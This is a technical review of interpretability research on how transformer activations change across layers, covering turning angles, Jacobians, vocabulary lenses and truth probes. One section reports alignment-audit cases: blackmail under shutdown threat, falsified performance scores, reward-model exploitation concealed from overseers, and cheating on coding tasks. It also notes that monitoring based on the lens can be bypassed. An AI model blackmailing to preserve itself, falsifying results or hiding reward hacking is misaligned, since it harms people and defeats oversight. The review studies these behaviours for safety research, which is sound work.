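Directions for real concepts turn a great deal between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) identified the range of layers over which each of 17 types of concept forms in a model, and compared the concept's main direction at the start and end of that range. Across 493 pairs of concept and model, the average cosine similarity was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. The similarity was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of pairs and below 0.1 in 15.4 percent. The average is still far higher than it would be for random directions, so the later direction keeps something of the earlier one. But a probe fitted at the start of the range would miss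 most of what separates the concept by the end.

### Following one activation through the layers

For a single token, let h₀ be the embedding and h₁, h₂ and so on the activations after each layer. The *step* at layer l is the difference between h_l and the activation before it, which is exactly what the layer added to the residual stream. Four quantities describe the path:

- **Step length:** the length of one step. Dividing it by the length of the activation before the step gives the *relative displacement*.
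- **Total length:** the sum of all the step lengths.
- **Straight-line distance:** the distance from the first activation to the last.
- **Turning angle:** the angle between one step and the next, which is 0 degrees if the path continues straight on and 180 degrees if it doubles back.

Turning angles alone do not show how far a path ends from its start. For example, the path through (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) has three steps of length 1, so its total length is 3. The straight-line distance from start to end is √5, or about 2.24, and the ratio of total length to straight-line distance is about 1.34. The path turns left by 90 degrees and then right by 90 degrees. If it had turned left both times, the turning angles would be the same size, but it would have ended at (0, 1), at a straight-line distance of 1, and the ratio would be 3.

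The length of a token's path through the layers and how sharply it turns can also vary separately. *Curved Inference* (2025) found that the paths with the sharpest turns tended to be shorter overall, and the longest paths tended to be straighter.

### What to expect by default

Activations at adjacent layers are similar partly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there. If the output is small relative to the existing activation, the sum stays close to that activation. For example, if an activation has length 10 and the layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 2, the new activation has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the old one, whatever the added vector represents.

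In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured this continuity in Llama 3.1 8B by correlating each coordinate's values from one block to the next, at the last token of 1,000 texts. The correlations exceeded 0.8 even in early layers. An update unrelated to the existing value, with about half as much variance, would already give a correlation of 0.8, so this result is less striking than it sounds. They also found that steps became longer with depth, most steeply in the final third, while the cosine similarity between successive activations rose. Both can happen because the residual stream itself grows, so a longer step can still change its direction less.

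The first layer can be an exception. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reports that GPT-2's average activation on random tokens was 10.9 times as long after the first layer as before it, and 110 times as long by the last. The cosine similarity between the embeddings and the activations at every later layer was close to zero. When a layer's output is ten times as long as its input, adding the input back changes the result very little.

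Turning angles also need a baseline. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a path made of random steps turns by about 90 degrees at every layer, with a typical deviation of about 2 degrees in 768 dimensions. Such a path also looks indirect. Twelve perpendicular steps of length 1 have a total length of 12 and a straight-line distance of √12, or about 3.5, so the path is about 3.5 times as long as the straight line. With 32 steps, this ratio is about 5.7, so it rises with the number of layers even when nothing else changes.

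The 90-degree baseline applies to random steps. If the activations were instead at unrelated random positions, each step would partly reverse the previous one, and the turning angle would be about 120 degrees. Shuffling the order of the layers, a common control, therefore need not give 90 degrees.

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, measured the angle between consecutive layer updates, calling angles below 80 degrees flat and those above 100 sharp. In one paragraph processed by BERT, the sharpest turns came at the word "to", while "the", "is" and "of" took flatter paths. They found more sharp and flat angles than chance would produce, and took this as evidence that the space of representations is curved, by analogy with general relativity. The excess shows that consecutive updates are related, but it doesn't by itself show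 that the space is curved, because a path through ordinary flat space also turns by more than 90 degrees when one layer partly undoes what the previous layer added.

### Whether harder prompts take more curved paths

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) asked whether the shape of the path depends on the task. They ran 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens through GPT-2 small (12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). The prompts fell into five families of 30: words from a few categories such as animals, rewordings, analogies, multi-step reasoning, and ambiguous words in context. For most prompts, they averaged the activations over all tokens at each layer and tracked that average from layer to layer.

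The average turning angles, in radians, were:

| Model | Rewordings | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.27 | 0.71 |

Pandey and colleagues report turning angles of about 15 to 18 degrees for rewordings and 41 to 48 degrees (0.71 to 0.83 radians) for reasoning. The paper's abstract gives the second range for reasoning and analogies together, but its results section gives a lower range for analogies, 0.54 to 0.61 radians. Reasoning prompts also had the longest paths. The researchers suggest that turning angles could indicate how much computation a prompt requires, without labels or probes.

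In control tests on models with random weights, the differences between families fell below 0.05 radians. Shuffling the layers removed the other patterns that depended on depth, and assigning prompts to random categories removed the tendency of related prompts to cluster in later layers. The results therefore depend on training and on the order of the layers. However, none of the controls compared prompts of the same length, even though a reworded phrase such as "a cat" is much shorter than a reasoning problem.

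Text length matters because the steps are averaged over tokens. Suppose that each token's step has two perpendicular parts of equal length, one shared by all the tokens and one individual to each. In an average over ten tokens, the shared part keeps its length while the individual parts mostly cancel. If the shared part goes straight on and the individual parts turn by 90 degrees, a single token's path turns by 60 degrees, but the average turns by only 25. If instead the shared part turns and the individual parts go straight on, the average turns by 85 degrees. Averaging could therefore create a gap as large as the reported one, or hide part of a larger one, depending on what the tokens have in common. The random-weight control does not settle this, because training may have produced the shared part, as it does with massive activations. A better test would follow a single token in rewordings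 and reasoning problems of equal length.

The form of the prompt may also matter. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) measured the paths of words in English stories processed by Qwen3-4B. Paths were straighter at the last word of a sentence, with smaller turns and a lower ratio of total length to straight-line distance. Human readers slow down on these words, and more grammatical relations have to be resolved there, so if sharper turns meant more computation, we might have expected sharper turns at these words.

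This result has an averaging problem of its own. He and colleagues assigned punctuation to the word before it and averaged the tokens of each word, so the last word of a sentence usually included an extra token, which could have straightened its path. Even if it didn't, prompts that end in full stops may not be comparable with bare phrases.

Some of the numbers reported by Pandey and colleagues are also hard to reconcile. For GPT-2, the cosine similarities between adjacent layers range from 0.35 to 0.85, so the averaged activation changes direction by at least 32 degrees at each layer and by about 500 degrees in total. Each new activation is the old one plus a step, so its direction can only swing towards that of the step. The activation's total change in direction therefore cannot exceed the total turning of the steps by more than 180 degrees. For rewordings, the steps make 11 turns averaging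 0.31 radians, or 195 degrees in total, so the activation can turn by at most 375 degrees. Both sets of numbers can be right only if rewordings had much higher similarities than the other prompts. The caption of another figure also refers to "mock data". The results need replication before anyone relies on their exact values.

In GPT-2, the distance between activations for two senses of an ambiguous word such as "bank" grew from 0.11 at the embedding to 0.67 at the last layer, while pairs of unambiguous words stayed close together. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra instead found the largest separation in the middle layers.

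It is also unclear how well findings from small models apply to larger ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* fitted linear maps from the activations of a shallow model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. If so, patterns found in small models may also appear in larger ones, but the turning angle at each layer would be smaller. For example, a gradual turn of 90 degrees takes 9 degrees per layer over ten layers, but only 3 over thirty. The average angle for reasoning was 0.78 radians in GPT-2 and only slightly smaller, 0.71, in Qwen2.5, which has more than twice as many layers. Qwen2.5 is therefore probably not following the same path as GPT-2 in smaller steps.

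### Rotation and remainder at each layer

Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, measured relative displacement and computed Procrustes alignments between every pair of adjacent layers in six instruction-tuned models as they wrote code and translated between languages. Relative displacement was typically larger in the early and late layers than in the middle third. The rotation's size was nearly constant across depth, but the remainder left after alignment varied and was largest at the final layer.

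Within each model, how far each layer moved the activations hardly changed from one condition to another, except that the final layer moved them farther and left a larger remainder when the model generated text in languages other than English. Distance therefore seems to depend mostly on the model and the layer. This doesn't contradict the results of Pandey and colleagues, since two paths can have the same step lengths but different turning angles. But it makes distance a poor indicator of how hard a task is, and Bhattacharya and Kolli explicitly do not interpret their measurements as computational effort.

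The size of a rotation R can be measured by ‖R − I‖, its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. For a random rotation in d dimensions, this distance is about √(2d), or 90.5 when d = 4,096. For a rotation that turns every vector by 10 degrees in the same space, it is 11.2. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained separately from different starting points, and found that the rotations between them had distances within 0.1 percent of √(2d). The copies appear to have learned similar representations in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotations between layers of the same model should be much smaller, because the layers share a residual stream.

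A nearly constant rotation could also come partly from estimation. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million parameters, and most of them are poorly determined when activations are concentrated in a few directions. If noise affects those parameters in the same way at every layer, the measured rotation could be similar across layers whatever the model is doing. Testing the fitted rotation on new texts would show how much of it is real.

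### Splitting an update into a token-wise part and a remainder

Procrustes alignment fits a single rotation to all the tokens at a layer. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) instead lets the map vary with the activation. For each activation, Yoo found the 64 most similar activations at the same layer and fitted a simple map, usually a matrix of limited rank, to predict where the next layer would send them. Applying this map to the original activation gives the *token-wise* part of the update, so called because it uses nothing from the other tokens in the text. The remainder is the part the map fails to predict.

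Yoo tested five transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters and two Mamba models, which carry information between tokens without attention. In both kinds of model, the token-wise part pointed in almost the same direction as the full update, while the remainder often pointed more than 60 degrees away from it. Yoo concludes that the remainder is a distinct component rather than a small correction.

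Much of this separation follows from the method. A least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its predictions across the examples it was fitted to, since any correlation would allow a better fit. We would therefore expect even a remainder of pure noise to be nearly perpendicular to the token-wise part.

Yoo then replaced the real activation with the token-wise prediction, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Larger prediction errors went with larger changes in output. The average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.91 in the four Pythia models and 0.61 and 0.87 in the Mamba models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo takes this as evidence that the remainder contains a disproportionate share of the important computation, but a larger error of almost any kind should change the output more. To support Yoo's claim, the study would need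 to show that removing the remainder changes the output more than adding a random vector of the same length, and it does not report that comparison.

The token-wise part can include contributions from attention as well as from the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. By the middle of the network, an activation contains information from earlier tokens. If attention adds similar vectors to similar activations, the fitted map can predict those vectors, and they count as token-wise. The remainder also depends on which maps are allowed. For transitions that linear maps predicted poorly, small neural networks reduced the average error from 62 to 57 percent of the next activation's length and raised the correlation with output changes from 0.06 to 0.53. Yoo therefore treats the remainder as relative to the chosen maps, not as a fixed part of the model. The study tested no model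 above 1.4 billion parameters, so it leaves open how the split changes with scale.

### How a layer responds to small changes

While the measurements so far describe where activations go, the *Jacobian* of a layer describes how its output would change if its input were slightly different. It is a matrix J whose entries give the change in each output coordinate per unit change in each input coordinate, so a small change δ in the input changes the output by about Jδ. Because of the residual connection, J = I + R, where the identity matrix I passes the change through unaltered and R is the response of the layer's two blocks.

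If J is symmetric, it stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular axes. A matrix that is not symmetric can lengthen a vector even when all its eigenvalues are between 0 and 1. For example, if J has rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5), both eigenvalues are 0.5, and applying J repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector towards zero. But the first application sends (0, 1) to (5, 0.5), which is about five times as long and points in a different direction. A matrix like this one, which lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, is called *non-normal*.

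*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for 1,000 text samples and averaged the results. These models are several times larger than those studied by Pandey and colleagues or Yoo. The paper also included an untrained version of OLMo, which helps separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

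They compared the 64 input directions that each layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions in which the amplified changes appear. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same subspace, as they do for a symmetric matrix. Unrelated sets in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 0.016.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
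| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In all three trained models, early layers move changes into new directions, and late layers mostly preserve their direction. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a shift from rotation to symmetry. Their measurements suggest that the residual connection explains the shift, although they say it does not. In Llama, the overlap for R alone stays below about 0.20 at every layer, so the blocks themselves never become close to symmetric. As the blocks' size relative to the whole Jacobian falls from 0.96 to 0.52, more of the change passes through the residual connection unaltered, which makes late layers look symmetric.

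"Rotation" is also a loose description of the early layers. A true rotation stretches every direction equally, but Llama's early layers stretch some directions about a million times as much as others. In the middle layers, the difference is only 100-fold to 1,000-fold, which fits the quieter middle third that Bhattacharya and Kolli found. Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues are complex, which indicates some rotation. But about 99 percent would be complex in a random matrix of this size, so this figure is weak evidence about what the models have learned.

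They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to measure how a small change at the first layer affects the last. In Llama, the product has an effective rank of 6.7, so almost all of the surviving change ends up in about seven directions, although the activations have 4,096 dimensions. The effective rank is 5.9 for Gemma, about 42 for trained OLMo and about 326 for untrained OLMo. The last figure may be too low because the calculation kept at most 512 directions. Small differences in how much each direction is amplified compound over many layers. If each of 32 layers amplified one direction by 20 percent and left the rest unchanged, that direction would end up about 340 times as strong as the others.

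To find what causes the narrowing, Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of every Jacobian while keeping its eigenvalues. The effective rank of the product of Llama's Jacobians rose from 7 to 45, and it rose by similar proportions in the other two models. Doubling the non-normal part lowered Llama's effective rank to 2.5. Replacing that part with random numbers of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216, so the narrowing depends on the particular structure that training produced. These calculations changed only the matrices, not the running model.

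A Jacobian describes only small changes around a given activation, and different texts may use different directions. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore go too far in concluding that the narrowing limits how many independent features can pass from the input to the output. Weaker directions can also matter when the effective rank is low. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B relied mostly on low-variance directions to answer science questions.

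The Jacobians also leave out most of what attention does. Fernando and Guitchounts passed the activation at each text's last token through the layer without the earlier tokens. Each attention head then had only one token to attend to, so a small change to the activation could not alter the head's attention weights. In an ordinary run, the same head would attend to many positions, and a small change could shift the weights among them and bring in different information. The reported narrowing therefore applies to layers that process a token alone, and the figure could differ if the calculation included the earlier tokens.

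## Reading intermediate layers in the model's vocabulary

Distances, angles and Jacobians describe how layers change activations, while a *lens* gives a rough idea of what an activation is about. It turns an intermediate activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a researcher reads the highest-scoring tokens at each layer. The three main lenses differ in how they account for the remaining layers.

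### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's own last step, normalisation followed by the unembedding matrix W, to the activation h at an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

The logit lens skips the remaining layers, so it works only if a direction represents the same concept at the earlier layer as at the last one. This is roughly true near the end of the network, but in earlier layers the direction for a concept can differ from its final direction by 70 degrees or more. For example, suppose the final word vectors are (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "Mars". If a middle layer represents Mars as (1, 0) and later layers rotate it by 90 degrees to (0, 1), the logit lens would decode the middle layer's activation for Mars as "red".

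Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, corrected for this by fitting a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, A could learn the 90-degree rotation, but it could also learn any other mapping that predicts the output. If "red" usually follows when the model represents Mars, A can map the Mars direction straight to "red". This gives the correct answer but doesn't show that the model represented Mars first.

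### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers proposed a third lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of fitting a map to the model's predictions, they measured how a small change to an activation at position t changes the final activations at t and at every later position t′. They averaged these effects over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

- J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over passages, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t
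- Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. J spans all the remaining layers and includes effects that attention carries to later tokens, unlike the single-layer Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the paper, the researchers measured the effect at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

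The averaging separates a concept from its use in one context. To use made-up numbers, suppose a small push along the Mars direction has these effects on the word scores:

| Text asks for | "Mars" | "red" | "two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planet's colour | +0.4 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Its number of moons | +0.4 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Its name | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.57 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

The push promotes "red" most in the first context, but it promotes "Mars" most on average across contexts, so the lens labels the direction "Mars".

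The researchers compared the lenses on a prompt whose answer is "red" and which requires the model to identify Mars first. Here and below, depth is a percentage of the way through the network:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 38 to 58 percent | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| Later layers | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |

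In another prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The Jacobian lens ranked 21 first about 71 percent of the way through the model's layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the step most often, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. The tuned lens recovered it least often, but the tests put it at a disadvantage because they counted only concepts that differed from the output, which the tuned lens is designed to predict. It predicted the output better than the other two at every depth, while the Jacobian lens did worst. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every text.

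Interventions give a better reason to prefer the Jacobian lens. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for it.

### What the J-space is

The Jacobian lens assigns each token a vector at each layer, which is the token's row of the matrix WJ. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, these vectors can span the whole activation space, so their span would not distinguish one region from the rest. The researchers therefore defined the *J-space* as the set of weighted sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights.

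Suppose a plane contains three lens vectors, 120 degrees apart, one of which is (1, 0). Combinations of up to two vectors reach every point in the plane, but if combinations can use only one, the J-space consists of three rays. The nearest point on those rays to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which is its J-space component. The remainder, (0, 1), lies outside the J-space.

Most of the variance in real activations lies outside what a small set of lens vectors can explain. At each layer, the researchers added lens vectors until another one improved the fit no more than a random vector would. This took about 25 vectors in the middle layers, and together they explained at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what random vectors explained.

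Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens across all layers, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all the names appeared after the first few items, including names it hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category, which the lens displays as many words. When the list switched from animals to colours, most of the animal names disappeared within a few words.

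The limit also depends on the task. When the researchers told the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two concepts, both concepts often appeared at the same token, but a concept and the answer to a sum almost never appeared together. With the concept added, the answer ranked among the top five tokens in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent.

### Where the readouts become readable

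The lens produces noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. From about 38 to 92 percent of the model's depth, it produces abstract words that often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it mostly gives the next token. In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" in the middle layers and "edly" in the last ones.

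The researchers acknowledge that the noise in early layers could come from the lens rather than the model. Early lens vectors occupy only a small part of the activation space. Fernando and Guitchounts found that changes at the first layer persist to the last layer along only a few directions, and such narrowing would make an averaged Jacobian insensitive to much of what an early activation contains.

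The researchers also tested the boundary without the lens, by replacing the embedding of a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings, using 16 pairs and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the weights changed. From about 38 percent of depth, it stayed close to one country until the weights crossed a threshold, then switched to the other. So something does change near the boundary, although most of the shift from smooth to abrupt took place between about 21 and 42 percent of depth rather than at one layer.

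### Changing the J-space and removing it

The researchers swapped one concept for another to test whether later layers use these representations. If an activation has a component of 3 along the "spider" vector and 0.5 along a perpendicular "ant" vector, the swap exchanges these values and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

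In a more demanding test, the researchers found directions for the hidden concepts without the lens, by comparing average activations. They split each direction into a J-space component, which typically held 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space components changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 questions, compared with 28 percent for the remainders. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed, the remainders' success rate fell to 6 percent. This is the best evidence that this kind of reasoning depends mostly on a small part of the activation.

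The same swap can affect several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But the method worked unevenly, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes across four categories from 76 to 101 of 192 trials. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match any single token's vector.

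Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when they use the same information as tasks that do. The researchers gave the model eight passages and, in the J-space, swapped the name of each passage's language for another, such as Spanish for French. The model then named the wrong language and chose an author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in the original language. In 11 other passages, it broke lines at about the right width with no numbers in the readout. Numbers appeared when it had to report the length of a line, and swapping them changed its answer. The counting curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku could therefore guide line breaks without appearing in a word-based readout.

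The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position in a band of layers, sparing tokens that were already likely outputs. When the band was widest, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero. Fourteen tasks showed how selective the damage was:

- Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment, grammatical acceptability and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected.
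- Summaries, translation, analogies, recall of trivia and sonnets fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5.
- Mathematics problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

Performance fell on open-ended trivia but not on multiple-choice questions, so the division is not simply between recall and reasoning. The experiment removed ten vectors, which leaves much of the J-space in place because about 25 are usually active. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, nevertheless describes the experiment as deleting the J-space entirely.

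### What the lens showed in alignment audits

Several of the paper's examples come from safety tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model writes anything, the lens gives "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown, and "fake" and "fictional" near the start. Words such as "scandal" and "threat" fit the content of the emails as well as they fit any plan the model might have.

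The researchers therefore removed the vectors for 28 tokens related to testing and fiction. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180. This suggests that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour, although it still declined to blackmail in 93 percent of runs. The researchers compared the altered model with an unaltered one, so they can't rule out that removing the vectors for 28 unrelated tokens would also have increased blackmail. The unaltered model also wrote about its suspicion in most runs, so what the lens showed was mostly already visible in the text.

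Other cases depended more on the lens. Opus 4.5 received invented search results and ignored them without comment, while the lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Opus 4.6 edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens gave "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The researchers chose these cases individually, so they don't show how often similar words appear during honest work.

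Models with known faults allow a better comparison. One model learned to cheat on coding tasks after being fine-tuned on documents about cheating and then trained with reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, "fake", "secretly" and related words appeared in the intermediate-layer readouts at the start of its answers, but almost never in a normal model's. These words were already common before the reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect what the model had read rather than an intention to deceive. A second model had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The Jacobian lens gave "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens gave neither. In both experiments the researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not.

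They also used the lens to score whether Opus 4.6 recognised a test, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". The score separated positions flagged by another interpretability method, which translates activations into sentences, from a sample of unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853. The other method can be wrong, so the AUROC measures agreement between the two methods. An automated investigator did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the other method on four of six transcripts. It did much worse with the lens on the other two, where the claims it had to check were more specific than a list of words could support.

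To test the connection between words and behaviour in another way, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty when someone interrupted its work with a question. Its average dishonesty score then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in tests where nobody asked for a reflection. Removing the ethics-related vectors that had become more active after training raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. On a second test of deception, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

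### Single words, and the case for a workspace

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so it displays "blackmail" as "black" and a reader has to guess the rest. Its output is an unstructured list, which may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts in the middle layers. They consider the J-space an approximation to whatever structure the model uses, and do not claim that monitoring it would be enough to detect misaligned plans. A harmful behaviour that had become automatic might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does.

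They tried two extensions. The *template lens* averages activations from passages that lead up to a chosen word, then compares them with activations before other words. It works about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The *oracle lens* trains another model to describe an activation in short phrases, such as "personal leverage over him" in the blackmail test. It takes much more compute, and its phrases accounted for, on average, 31 percent of the variance in rescaled activations.

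The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in the brain when a limited shared system makes it available to many specialised processes. The researchers claim that the model has something that functions similarly, and take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Part of their evidence is that the feed-forward blocks amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions.

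Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcomed the comparison. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also list differences from the brain, including the lack of recurrent activity within a forward pass and a capacity that looks larger than the three or four items of human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for tests of whether ambiguous inputs produce an all-or-nothing response and whether two tasks interfere with each other. The experiments on mixed country names and simultaneous tasks address those requests, but they still consider it unclear whether the capacity limits resemble human ones.

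Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, in the same collection, distinguish three claims. They find strong evidence for the weakest, that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters and how it affects other processes. The strongest adds specialised modules that all receive the same information. They consider the evidence for a unified stream suggestive but inconclusive. They point out that the lens selects vectors for their effect on output, so those vectors should also have large effects inside the network, even if each works through a different mechanism.

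In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. The replication matters because most of the original experiments used Claude models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect.

### Whether different measures find the same phases

Many researchers divide a network into phases by depth. The Jacobian lens suggests three, which its developers call sensory, workspace and motor. Several measures from earlier sections also single out the middle of the network:

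| What characterises the middle phase | Models | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Readable Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 to 92 percent |
| Low entropy across a text's tokens (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | Six open models | 20 to 85 percent |
| High intrinsic dimension (Cheng and colleagues) | Four models of about 7 billion parameters | 20 to 60 percent |
| Smaller steps between layers (Bhattacharya and Kolli) | Six instruction-tuned models | Middle third |

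The boundaries differ between measures. The entropy valley starts much earlier than the range the lens picks out, although *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites entropy as another measure that picks out approximately the same range. The rows come from different models, which could account for some of the disagreement. Another part exists because the entropy valley depends largely on the length of the first token's activation, which has no obvious connection with whether a lens can read the other tokens.

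The boundaries of the lens's middle phase are also approximate. The researchers sampled 25 layers, about four percentage points apart in depth, and note that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual or has further subdivisions.

The number of phases depends on the method used to identify them. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones while models ran. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages, in which the model combines tokens into larger units, builds up features of the text, assembles candidate predictions, and finally suppresses irrelevant features to settle the output.

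Comparing the three lenses also gives four ranges of layers, because the logit lens becomes useful only in the second half of the workspace band. These ranges do not fully correspond to the four stages, because the third stage is about forming next-token predictions, while the Jacobian lens at that depth still mostly gives concepts that the model is not about to output.

Agreement on three broad phases would be weak evidence in any case. The first layers start from the current token and the last ones must produce the next, so almost any measure that responds to either task will distinguish the two ends from the middle. Where the phases begin and end is more informative, and it matters when researchers choose which layer to probe. For example, a layer at 30 percent of depth would fall within the entropy valley and the peak in intrinsic dimension, but before the Jacobian lens becomes readable.

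## How truth directions vary with layer, subject matter and prompt

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found their truth directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using short factual statements given to the model without instructions. The same procedure can give a different direction at another layer, or with other subjects or prompts. Sometimes the change is large enough to reverse a probe's classifications.

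### From early layers to late ones

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, and report most of their results for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they scored nearly every false statement higher than the true ones. From the middle layers on, they classified both kinds correctly. Testing the probes only on affirmative statements would not have revealed this difference between the early and middle layers.

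The reversal comes from a change in the relative strength of the general and polarity-sensitive directions that Bürger and colleagues described. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. If the two directions are perpendicular, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements have a cosine of about −0.58 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger and colleagues had observed the model partway through this change, and that the two-dimensional structure is a stage of processing rather than a fixed property.

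They also describe the early probes as reading surface features such as polarity, but the training statements contained no negations, so polarity could not have separated the true ones from the false ones. The probes more likely used the "close association" between city and country that Marks and Tegmark proposed, which requires some knowledge of geography.

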